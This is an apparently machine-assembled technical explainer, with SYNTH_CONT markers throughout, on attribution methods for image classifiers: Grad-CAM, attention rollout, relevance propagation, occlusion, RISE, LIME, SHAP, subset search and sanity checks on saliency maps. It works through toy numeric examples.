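In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient of the class score with respect to map k is w_k/Z at every position, so its average, α_k, is also w_k/Z. Before the final ReLU, Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, with no retraining. It also works for outputs other than class scores, such as a word in an image caption.

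In other networks, the gradient varies across positions, and averaging discards this variation. Suppose the three regions of the toy classifier are the three cells of a single feature map, and the image is (1, 1, 0). Regions a and b are saturated, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5), with an average of 1/6. Grad-CAM's map is (1/6, 1/6, 0). It highlights a and b, which supply the whole score, but the weight comes entirely from the gradient at c, the dark region. If brightening c lowered the score at the same rate, the weight would be −1/6 and the map would be blank, even though a and b would still supply the whole score.

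### What the final ReLU deletes

A 2 by 2 grid shows the effect of the third step. Feature map one has the value 1 in the top left, feature map two has the value 2 in the bottom right, and all other values are 0. The maps' weights are 0.5 and −0.2, respectively.

| Position | Map one × 0.5 | Map two × −0.2 | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
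| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The pattern in the bottom right is evidence against the class, and the ReLU removes it. If the class score is the sum over positions before the ReLU, as in CAM, it is 0.1. A second class with weights of 0.5 and 0 would have a score of 0.5 and the same Grad-CAM map. The map therefore doesn't show whether a class has no evidence against it or enough to cancel most of its support.

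Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they expected positions with negative values to belong to other classes in the image. Removing it raised their localization error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for locating objects, but it doesn't show that the values it removes had no effect on the score. They also propose reversing the sign of the gradients to make a second map, which shows the evidence against a class. In the example, this map has 0.4 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The two maps need a common scale, because scaling each to its own maximum would make 0.4 look as strong as 0.5.

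### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM can leave parts of an object faint. To highlight the relevant regions more evenly, *Grad-CAM++* (2017) replaces the plain average of gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones:

w_k = Σ_ij α_ij ReLU(∂S_c/∂A^k_ij), where α_ij = D₂ / (2D₂ + D₃ Σ_ab A^k_ab)

D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to the value at position (i, j). The rest of the method is the same as in Grad-CAM.

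*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the elaborate weighting in Grad-CAM++ amounts to averaging only the positive gradients. The paper also reports that some software already does this under the name "Grad-CAM", so two maps with that label may come from different formulas.

Using only positive gradients removes evidence against the class before the final ReLU is applied. If every gradient for map two in the 2 by 2 example is −0.2, its weight becomes 0. The final map does not change, because the two feature maps are active in different places. If both were active in the top left, Grad-CAM would give that position 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, while the positive-gradient version would give it 0.5.

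### The coarse grid

Many current networks end with feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell is 32 pixels wide, and 49 values cover 50,176 pixels. Software usually interpolates between the cells, which smooths the map but adds no information about where the evidence lies. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which compares attribution methods across network designs, shows maps for several transformers with visible square blocks whose edges coincide with the cell boundaries.

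VGG's last feature maps have 14 by 14 positions, so each cell is 16 pixels wide. Even at this resolution, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM missed the thin frames of bicycles. Earlier layers have finer grids but respond to local features, and the maps became worse at locating the object as the team used earlier layers.

Selvaraju and colleagues also introduce Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. On a picture of a tiger cat and a dog, the result clearly shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. The Grad-CAM map determines which animal appears, and the guided backpropagation map adds the fine detail. Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image whatever the class, so the visible stripes are weak evidence that the network used them to recognise a tiger cat.

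### Attention rollout

Grad-CAM also works on a vision transformer if the patch vectors are arranged in a grid and each component of the vectors is treated as a feature map. The original vision transformer computes its scores from the class token alone, so the patch vectors that leave the last block have a gradient of zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use the patch vectors that enter that block.

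Attention weights can also serve as an attribution map. Each attention layer uses learned linear transformations to turn every vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between positions i and j is Z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the dimension of the query vector. A softmax over j converts the matches into attention weights A_ij, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j A_ij v_j. The class token's attention weights show how much of each patch's value enters the class token's output.

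Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, combines these weights across layers:

R_l = ½(A_l + I) R_(l−1), with R_0 = I

A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over the layer's parallel sets of attention weights (heads). The identity matrix I accounts for the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output, and the factor ½ keeps each row summing to 1. The map is the class token's row of the final matrix.

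In a single layer with a class token and two patches, if the class token's attention weights are 0.2 for itself, 0.7 for patch 1 and 0.1 for patch 2, its row in the rollout matrix is (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). With more layers, multiplying the matrices sums the weights of all paths from each patch to the class token.

These numbers are not contributions to a class score. The formula has no class term, so the map for "husky" is identical to the map for "flute". Attention weights are also never negative, so rollout cannot show evidence against a class. Most importantly, rollout leaves out the value vectors. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention layer's output at the class token, and v is a patch's value vector, the patch's contribution is closer to its attention weight times g · v. Suppose patches 1 and 2 have attention weights of 0.7 and 0.1, and g · v is −1 for patch 1 and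 4 for patch 2. The products are −0.7 and 0.4, so patch 1 lowers the score even though it has seven times the attention weight of patch 2, which raises it.

Even this product is an approximation. Changing a patch would also change the attention weights, and after the first layer each patch's vector already contains information from other patches. In rollout, repeated multiplication also tends to even out the differences between patches.

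### BiCAM

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduces BiCAM, which multiplies the class token's attention weight for each patch by the dot product of the patch's value and the gradient. It then sums the results over all heads and the last two-thirds of the layers. BiCAM applies no ReLU, so the map keeps both positive and negative values. In the paper's example of an elephant beside a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reverses the signs.

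Su and Luo claim that their method, using one forward and one backward pass, has better localization and faithfulness than attention rollout and two methods that combine attention with gradients or relevance. They caution that a negative value describes the effect of a very small change, so it doesn't establish that removing the zebra would raise the score for "tusker".

BiCAM also softens the attention weights by dividing the matches by 2 before the softmax, so the weights in the product differ from those the network used. In Su and Luo's tests on VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, this setting and the default choice of layers gave the best overlap with the objects. Using all the layers, or softening the weights further, gave higher faithfulness scores. The default settings therefore favour maps that fit the object over maps that best predict the effect of removing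 patches.

Su and Luo also use the ratio of positive to negative attribution to detect images altered to fool the classifier. They measure how far the ratio moves from its value on the unaltered image, but a detector in ordinary use would not have that image. They have not compared this approach with dedicated detectors.

### Passing relevance through attention

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention by adding rules for the softmax and for products of activations.

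Working backward through attention, AttnLRP first reaches the product of the attention weights and the values. For an output u × v, gradient times input assigns the full product to both u and v, which doubles the total. AttnLRP instead assigns half of the relevance to each factor. For example, if the product of 0.5 and 4 has relevance 2, each factor receives 1. AttnLRP later applies the same rule to the product of the queries and the keys.

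For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation at the current matches. With the softmax's derivative filled in, the rule that Nishankar and colleagues give becomes

R(Z_ij) = Z_ij × (R(A_ij) − A_ij Σ_k R(A_ik))

A match's relevance therefore depends on whether its attention weight has more or less than its proportional share of the total relevance. Suppose two patches have matches of 1.10 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the first weight has all the relevance, which totals 1. The first match receives 1.10 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.27 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.73 goes to the constant term of the linear approximation and is not attributed to either patch.

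Adding 1 to both matches also changes the split. The two shares become 0.52 and −0.25, even though the attention weights and the network's output stay the same. As with ordinary LRP, the attributions can depend on how the network's calculation is arranged.

### Windowed attention, linear attention and missing class tokens

Many newer transformers lack the structure these methods assume. Swin computes attention only within small windows of patches, shifts the windows between layers, and merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which combines the keys and values before applying each query to the result. This saves computation because the network never calculates a weight for every pair of patches. Neither model has a class token.

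| Method | What it relies on | Windowed attention | Linear attention | No class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | A final grid whose positions match places in the image | Grid remains, but is coarse | Grid remains, but each position mixes in the whole image | No obstacle |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights between all patches, and a class token | No matrix covers all patches | No softmax weights to read | No row to read |
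| AttnLRP | A relevance rule for every operation | No published rule for merging patches | No published rule for the linear version | No obstacle in itself |

BiCAM also starts from the class token's attention. For Swin, Su and Luo replace the class token with the pooled output and use the network's last two stages.

Grad-CAM's failure is the hardest to notice because the method still returns a map. In Nishankar and colleagues' comparison, its maps for EfficientViT often peaked away from the object. They confirmed that the network has a 7 by 7 final grid, and found that feature strength varied much less across positions than in Swin. They propose that linear attention spreads information from the whole image to every position, so a grid position no longer represents one part of the image. They measured this on only 20 images, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

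Grad-CAM++ has a separate problem with global attention, which covers the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues argue that the denominator of α_ij can then approach zero, which magnifies small errors. On MaxViT, which alternates between local and global attention, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of 100 images.

### HiLRP

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) divides the operations in current vision transformers into four types and gives each type one relevance rule, in an attempt to avoid deriving new rules for each design.

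- **Linear maps**, including the merging of patches, share relevance in proportion to contributions, with extra weight on positive ones.
- **Products of activations** pass all their relevance to one factor and treat the other as a constant.
- **Normalization and gating**, which rescale activations by a number computed from them, treat that number as a constant.
- **Reindexing**, such as shifting windows, moves relevance to the corresponding positions without changing it.

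The third rule addresses a failure at normalization layers. Doubling the input to such a layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so gradient times input sums to roughly zero across the layer. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five newer transformers without rules for their additional operations, the total relevance fell to zero on four and rose to about three times the score on the fifth. The maps still located objects well, so a localization test would not have revealed the problem.

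HiLRP holds the attention weights fixed and sends all relevance through the values. Nishankar and colleagues report that this keeps 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule, although AttnLRP located objects better on the original vision transformer. Because the weights are fixed, the map shows which patches' values the network combined, but not why those patches received so much attention.

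Nishankar and colleagues claim that HiLRP is the only method they tested that remains valid across all the attention designs they studied, including windowed and linear attention. Its rules preserve relevance between patch vectors, but a method that is valid in this sense can still be incomplete at the pixels, where HiLRP's attributions sum to only 0.77 of the score on Swin and 0.13 on the smaller of two EfficientViT models. The four rules also don't cover MobileViT, which combines convolution with attention and normalizes over the whole feature map. Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to a missing final grid, but the same lead author's comparison found a 7 by 7 grid.

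## Attribution by covering parts of the image

One way to find out which parts of an image matter to a classifier is to cover some of them, run the classifier again and see how its output changes. Unlike methods that use gradients, relevance or feature maps from inside the network, this needs only inputs and outputs, so it works with any architecture. Nishankar and colleagues compared eight networks of different designs and could run three covering methods (occlusion, RISE and LIME) on all of them, whereas attention rollout and AttnLRP worked on only one.

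Covering is a more direct test than a gradient because it removes a whole region. But the result depends on which regions are covered together and what replaces them.

### Sliding a patch across the image

The simplest version, occlusion, comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, by Zeiler and Fergus. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also recorded the most probable label at each position, which became "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was visible. This second map partly shows what would have changed the label.

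In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but covering a wheel changed the class probability most. A strong response to a region is therefore weak evidence that the region affects the output.

Dividing a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 pixel patches without overlap gives a 14 by 14 grid, so the map takes 196 evaluations, plus one for the original image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) ran occlusion with a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. If the square stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction, which gives 441 covered images to evaluate, whereas a gradient map needs one backward pass.

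Patch size also affects what the map can show. A large patch can't separate neighbouring details, and a small one may leave enough of the object visible for the classifier to recognise it.

### When either of two regions is enough

The toy classifier shows how covering one region at a time can mislead. Its score is min(1, a + b) + 0.5c, which is 1.5 for the image (1, 1, 1). Covering a region sets its brightness to 0.

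| Covered | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.5 | 0 |
| b | 1.5 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 |
| a and b | 0.5 | 1 |

Covering one region at a time gives the map (0, 0, 0.5), the same as the gradient map. Each entry is correct, but the zeros don't mean that the classifier ignores a and b. These two regions decide the label, but they are redundant, so covering only one of them causes no drop. Covering both with a wider patch would cause a drop of 1.

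Photographs have similar redundancy when, for example, a classifier can recognise a car from either of two wheels. Covering combinations of patches would reveal this redundancy, but 196 patches have 19,110 pairs and about 10⁵⁹ subsets. The other covering methods choose a manageable number of combinations in different ways.

### Learned masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one informative combination by optimisation. They give every pixel a mask value between 0 (fully removed) and 1 (unchanged), and look for the mask m that minimises

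λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m))

Here Φ(x; m) is the image after masking, and f_c is the classifier's output for class c, which is the softmax probability in the paper's experiments. The other term measures how much of the image the mask removes, and λ weights this penalty. The best mask therefore lowers the probability a lot while removing little of the image.

They call this the deletion game. In the preservation game, the aim is to keep as little of the image as possible while maintaining the output. The two can give different results when regions are redundant, because deletion identifies evidence the classifier can't do without, while preservation identifies evidence that is sufficient by itself. In the toy classifier, a deletion mask has to remove both a and b to change the label, but a preservation mask needs to keep only one of them.

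The optimisation follows the gradient with respect to the mask for 300 steps. It needs more access to the network than occlusion does, but it uses information from many altered images, while a gradient map uses only the original. It is also faster than trying combinations blindly.

The result is an edit to the image, so anyone can check it by making the edit. On a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then covered each by hand and found that covering the spoon lowered the label's probability more. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of those they looked at. The spoon would then be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to it. In another test, they covered a truck's back bumper, which a different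 attribution method had highlighted, and the probability of the truck's class rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

### RISE

RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, replaces the search with random sampling. It makes N random masks, runs the classifier on each masked image, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that produced a high output:

A_i = (1 / (N × E[M_i])) Σ_n f(x ⊙ m_n) × m_n,i

In this formula, m_n,i is the value of mask n at pixel i, ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel, and E[M_i] is the average mask value at pixel i. If every mask value is 0 or 1, A_i estimates the classifier's average output over the masks that keep pixel i. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which offers a common framework for such methods, points out that this interpretation ignores the fact that enlarging the masks produces values between 0 and 1.

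Each RISE mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which every cell has a 50% chance of staying visible. RISE enlarges the grid to the size of the image, with smooth transitions between cells, then shifts it by a random amount. Masking each pixel independently would create an enormous number of possible masks and could cause erratic outputs, because small changes to many pixels can strongly affect a network. The experiments used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another convolutional network, compared with 196 evaluations for the simple occlusion grid.

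In the toy classifier, each region is kept half the time. If a is visible, the capped term is 1 and c adds 0.25 on average, for a total of 1.25. The same holds for b. If c is visible, it adds 0.5, and the capped term averages 0.75 because a and b are both hidden in a quarter of the masks. So all three regions get 1.25.

These values are average scores, so they are on a different scale from the score drops in occlusion. A region with no effect would get 1, the average over every mask, so a reader has to compare RISE's values with that average rather than with zero. RISE also lacks completeness, since the three attributions here sum to 3.75 although the score is 1.5.

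The scores also depend on how much of the image stays visible. If each region has an 80% chance of being visible, a and b score 1.40 and c scores 1.46. At 20%, a and b score 1.10 and c scores 0.86. When most of the image is visible, b can usually substitute for a, so a makes little difference. When most of it is hidden, a is often the only one of the two still visible.

In one photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" peaked on a black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. They also acknowledge that some of their maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample. Each map is an average over the sampled masks, and its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations of the classifier.

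### LIME

LIME, the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a surrogate model to the classifier's outputs on inputs near one image.

1. Divide the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels.
2. Choose random sets of segments to keep, and grey out the rest.
3. Record the classifier's output for each altered image.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this output from which segments are visible, with more weight on images close to the original.

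The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. Formally, LIME chooses the model g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is an altered image, z′ is its list of visible segments as zeros and ones, and D is the distance between z and the original image x. The width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most 10 segments to have a coefficient other than zero.

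To apply LIME to the toy classifier, treat each region as a segment, set covered regions to 0, and fit a linear model with a constant term to all eight combinations. With equal weights, the result is

g = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c

Regions a and b now get credit, because the fit includes images in which one of them is already missing. But no linear model can represent "either a or b is enough", so the fitted model is off by 0.25 on all eight images. For example, it predicts 1.75 for the original, whose score is 1.5.

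Narrowing the neighbourhood changes the attributions. The exact coefficients follow, where D² is the squared distance between the images, which here equals the number of covered regions.

| Width σ | Weight of an image with one region covered | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (equal weights) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
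| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

As σ shrinks, only the original and the images with one region covered influence the fit, so a and b fall towards 0 and LIME approaches the single-region occlusion map. A narrow neighbourhood describes small changes to this image better, but it hides the redundancy. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the choice of neighbourhood as part of the method's definition, which authors should report with the map.

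Segmentation also affects the attributions. If the software merges b and c into one segment, LIME with equal weights assigns 0.5 to a and 1 to the merged segment. A map that colours each segment by its coefficient would then show b twice as strongly as a, although the two are interchangeable in the formula. In a photograph, if one segment includes part of a dog and part of the sofa behind it, both parts get the same colour, so the map can't show which of them mattered.

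Ribeiro and colleagues describe two further limits. If a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of visible segments can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even near the image, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They recommend estimating how well the surrogate fits its samples and showing this estimate to the user. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took them about 10 minutes in 2016, nearly all of it spent running the classifier.

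LIME uses random sampling, so two runs on the same image can give different attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting LIME explanations involves sources of uncertainty and argues that users should not overlook them.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value from game theory divides a total among players who contribute jointly. In image attribution, the players are pixels or segments, and the total is the difference between the score of the full image and the score with everything covered. Imagine uncovering the segments one at a time in some order and crediting each with the change it causes. A segment's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

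φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of segments that excludes i. Here n is the number of segments, |T| is the size of T, and v(T) is the score when only the segments in T are visible. The fraction is the share of orderings of the segments in which exactly those in T come before i.

In the toy classifier, region a adds 1 to the score when it comes before b and 0 when it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so a's value is 0.5, and so is b's. Region c adds 0.5 in every order. The values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) sum to the full score of 1.5, as completeness requires, and match the Integrated Gradients values from a black baseline.

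Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a formal reason to prefer this division. They consider all methods, such as LIME and DeepLIFT, that explain an output as a constant plus one number per visible feature. They show that only Shapley values satisfy all three of their conditions for such methods.

- **Local accuracy**: the explanation adds up to the classifier's output for the original input.
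- **Missingness**: a feature that is absent from the original input gets zero.
- **Consistency**: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is visible, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's fit to the toy classifier violates local accuracy, because it predicts 1.75 instead of 1.5. The uniqueness result assumes that the score with a feature missing is already defined, so the choice of what fills the covered parts can still change the Shapley values. Later proofs also limit what a user can infer from Shapley values.

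Exact calculation is rarely possible. With 50 segments there are about 10¹⁵ sets, so software uses approximations, which Lundberg and Lee group under the name SHAP. Shapley sampling draws random orders of the segments and averages each segment's credit over them. Each order requires about 50 evaluations.

Kernel SHAP instead uses LIME's procedure with different weights. It forces the linear model to match the classifier on the full image and on the fully covered one, and gives every other set the weight

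(n − 1) / [ C(n, |T|) × |T| × (n − |T|) ]

where C(n, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, a fit to all possible sets gives the exact Shapley values, and a fit to a sample of them gives an estimate. For 50 segments, a set that keeps one segment has a weight of 0.02, and so does a set that leaves out only one. A set of 25 has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, partly because there are so many sets of that size.

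LIME's narrow neighbourhood gives high weight only to nearly complete images, where removing *a* does not change the output. Kernel SHAP gives the same weight to nearly empty images, where adding *a* raises the output by 1, so *a* keeps a value of 0.5. According to Lundberg and Lee, Kernel SHAP needs fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling for similar accuracy. They also propose Deep SHAP, which is faster because it passes multipliers backwards as DeepLIFT does, but it needs access to the network and gives only an approximation.

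### What to put in the covered area

Covering methods have to replace pixels rather than remove them, because the classifier needs a number at every position. The replacement can create an image unlike anything in the training data, such as a dog with a grey square over its face. If the score for "dog" then drops, the cause may be the loss of the face or the presence of the square, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

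Covering part of an image can itself add evidence. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the visible part is an oval on a plain background, and the classifier may label it "balloon" whatever the oval contains. Optimised masks are especially prone to this because the optimisation favours any change that lowers the output. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp-edged patterns to the sky when it should have removed a pole. Both masks made the classifier fail without showing what it normally relies on.

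To make such patterns hard to form, they learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shift the image by a few random pixels at each step so that the mask can't depend on exact positions. They then simplified the masks for 5,000 images and applied them with constant, noisy and blurred fills. All three fills quickly lowered the class probability, which suggests that the masked regions were important and that the effect didn't come from quirks of one fill.

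The common fills each have a weakness.

- **A constant colour** is simple but creates sharp edges and, like a black baseline, misses regions that already have that colour. LIME greys out segments in this way, though Lundberg and Lee describe a version that uses the average of neighbouring pixels.
- **Random pixel values** replace the grey square in a version of occlusion described by *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). They avoid a uniform patch but add a texture that photographs rarely contain.
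- **Blurring** removes fine detail without adding sharp edges. However, Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often recover what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings and the remaining colours, so blurring may remove too little.

In the toy classifier, a mid-grey fill gives the same result as a mid-grey baseline did for Integrated Gradients. Occlusion and Shapley values both assign zero to a and b, and no choice of combinations to cover can reveal their effect.

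A generative model, which produces new image content, can fill the gap more realistically. Averaging the score over many such fillings approximates what Sarpong and Commey call the conditional value, the expected score given the visible features. The altered images stay close to real ones, but estimating what could plausibly fill the gap is difficult. The marginal value is easier to estimate because the gap is filled with content from a reference distribution, such as other training images, whether or not it fits the visible part. The two values agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph almost never are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional value but often assume independence when they compute it.

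Realistic filling can also undo the removal. Suppose the toy image has a fourth region, d, that the classifier ignores but that always has the same brightness as c in the training data. If c is covered, a good generative model will use d to restore c to full brightness, so the score does not change and c seems irrelevant. Shapley values based on the conditional value would split c's credit evenly between c and d, because seeing either one reveals the brightness of both. This split is reasonable for finding which regions carry information about the score, but misleading for finding which regions the classifier uses.

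### Searching for the best subset

Some recent methods return to the search for informative combinations, using whole segments rather than a continuous mask. They add segments back to the covered image one by one, looking for an order that restores the class probability as early as possible. At each step, a greedy search tries every remaining segment and adds the one that raises the probability most. The number of trials grows with the square of the number of segments, so doubling the segments requires about four times as many trials.

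When regions are redundant, the ranking depends on how the search measures whether a segment helps. If it uses only the score of the visible segments, then in the toy classifier it picks a or b first, for a score of 1, and then c, which raises the score to 1.5. The other member of the pair comes last because it adds nothing. Two interchangeable regions therefore end up at opposite ends of the ranking, and which one comes first depends on an arbitrary tie-break.

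Many current searches also favor sets whose removal from the full image lowers the score. Under this combined objective, the toy classifier's three regions tie at every step. Adding b after a gains nothing when only those regions are visible, but removing b after a lowers the score by a full point, and the two effects balance.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the combined objective and reduces the number of trials. In each phase, it tests all remaining segments once, accepts the best, and discards those whose gain is a tiny fraction of the best one's. It then retests only the most promising candidates, in a window of 16 when the image has 50 segments. When these candidates' gains become too small, it starts a new phase with the segments it had set aside.

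Gu and colleagues compared PhaseWin with full greedy search on correctly classified ImageNet images, using three networks. They measured the insertion score, which is high when the class probability recovers early as segments are added back to the image. PhaseWin achieved about 95% of greedy search's insertion score with about 52% as many evaluations. On CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, PhaseWin scored 0.799 with 872 evaluations per image, while greedy search scored 0.824 with 1,736 and RISE scored 0.636 with 5,000.

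The trade-off is worse on images the classifier got wrong. When the team asked for evidence of the true label on these images, PhaseWin kept only about 87% of greedy search's insertion score. PhaseWin also has no general guarantee of quality. The usual theorem about greedy search requires each segment to help less as the set grows, and Gu and colleagues prove that the combined objective meets this condition only in trivial cases. Their own guarantees assume that the image divides into blocks of evidence and that most of a block's value comes from the first segment chosen in it.

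The comparison with RISE also favours the search methods, because they optimise something very close to the insertion score. Such optimisation can produce misleadingly high scores. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) trained a nested series of pixel masks to raise the class score as much as possible. The masks achieved the highest insertion scores in the paper's comparison, but they were fragmented and noisy, and the same optimisation could make a network output the target class from an entirely black image.

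To find out why, they identified the feature maps that supported the prediction on the original photograph and switched them off. The masks kept about 80% of their insertion score, so the label now depended largely on features that had not supported it in the original image. Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would push a value inside the network further from its value on the original image. A search over 50 whole segments has far less freedom to create unusual patterns than a mask over pixels, so it is probably less prone to this failure. However, its partly covered images are still unlike those the network was trained on.

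## Tests of whether an attribution map reflects the model

Insertion scores are one of several ways to grade an attribution map without knowing which pixels the correct map should mark. No one knows this for a trained network with millions of weights. A person's judgment of which pixels matter is a poor substitute, because the network may rely on something else, such as the spoons in ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce.

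Researchers test attribution maps indirectly. They scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes, remove the pixels the map marks as important and check whether the class score falls, or build images in which they know what the network has to use and check whether the map marks it. The results depend heavily on how they run each test.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

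*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the modest requirement that a map explaining a network should change when the network changes. An edge detector can't meet this requirement because it marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Since some attribution maps look strikingly similar to its output, looking at a map is not enough to tell whether it depends on the model.

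The weight test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used several networks, the largest being Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The researchers replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer that computes the scores and working down in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map. They also randomized each layer separately, leaving the others as trained, and got similar results.

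"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the training labels of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), then trained a network on each until it was over 95% accurate on the shuffled set. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If its map for a digit resembles the map from a network trained on the correct labels, the map can't be explaining how digits relate to their labels.

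The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed in the weight test, however much of the network was random. In the label test, guided backpropagation's map changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a reader could easily mistake it for a genuine explanation. The failure is consistent with Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the image when the weights are random.

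For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result of the randomization test depended on whether the attributions were compared with their signs or as absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With absolute values, the correlation with the original map stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the signs were kept.

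The difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a linear classifier is given an image of six pixels, three with brightness 1 and three with brightness 0. Its trained weights on the bright pixels are 3, −2 and 1, and the random weights that replace them are 2, 1 and −3.

| | Bright pixels | Black pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Map with trained weights | 3, −2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Map with random weights | 2, 1, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |

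The rank correlation between these two maps is −0.03 when the values keep their signs and 0.81 when only their absolute values are compared. The absolute values depend mainly on which pixels are bright, which is the same for both classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, especially for images that are mostly black, such as digits.

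Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much the multiplication matters by leaving it out of Integrated Gradients. On an Inception network, the resulting maps looked random once three layers had been randomized, and they were about half as similar to the original as maps from the usual version. For a text classifier, the attributions from both versions changed as soon as the weights did. The image results come from ten pictures at most, but they agree with the arithmetic above. The paper recommends comparing maps with and without the multiplication, although without it the attributions no longer sum to the change in score.

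Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Their numbers were right, but many published maps show only the strength of each attribution, which barely changes when the network's weights change.

### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide the result. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network may well respond to the digit, and the correct map for a trained network also marks it. The two maps can therefore match even if the attribution method is perfect. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, since many of its pictures show one centred object.

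In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Their corrected measure of how much the network affects the map averages over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [A(x; M_t) − A(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

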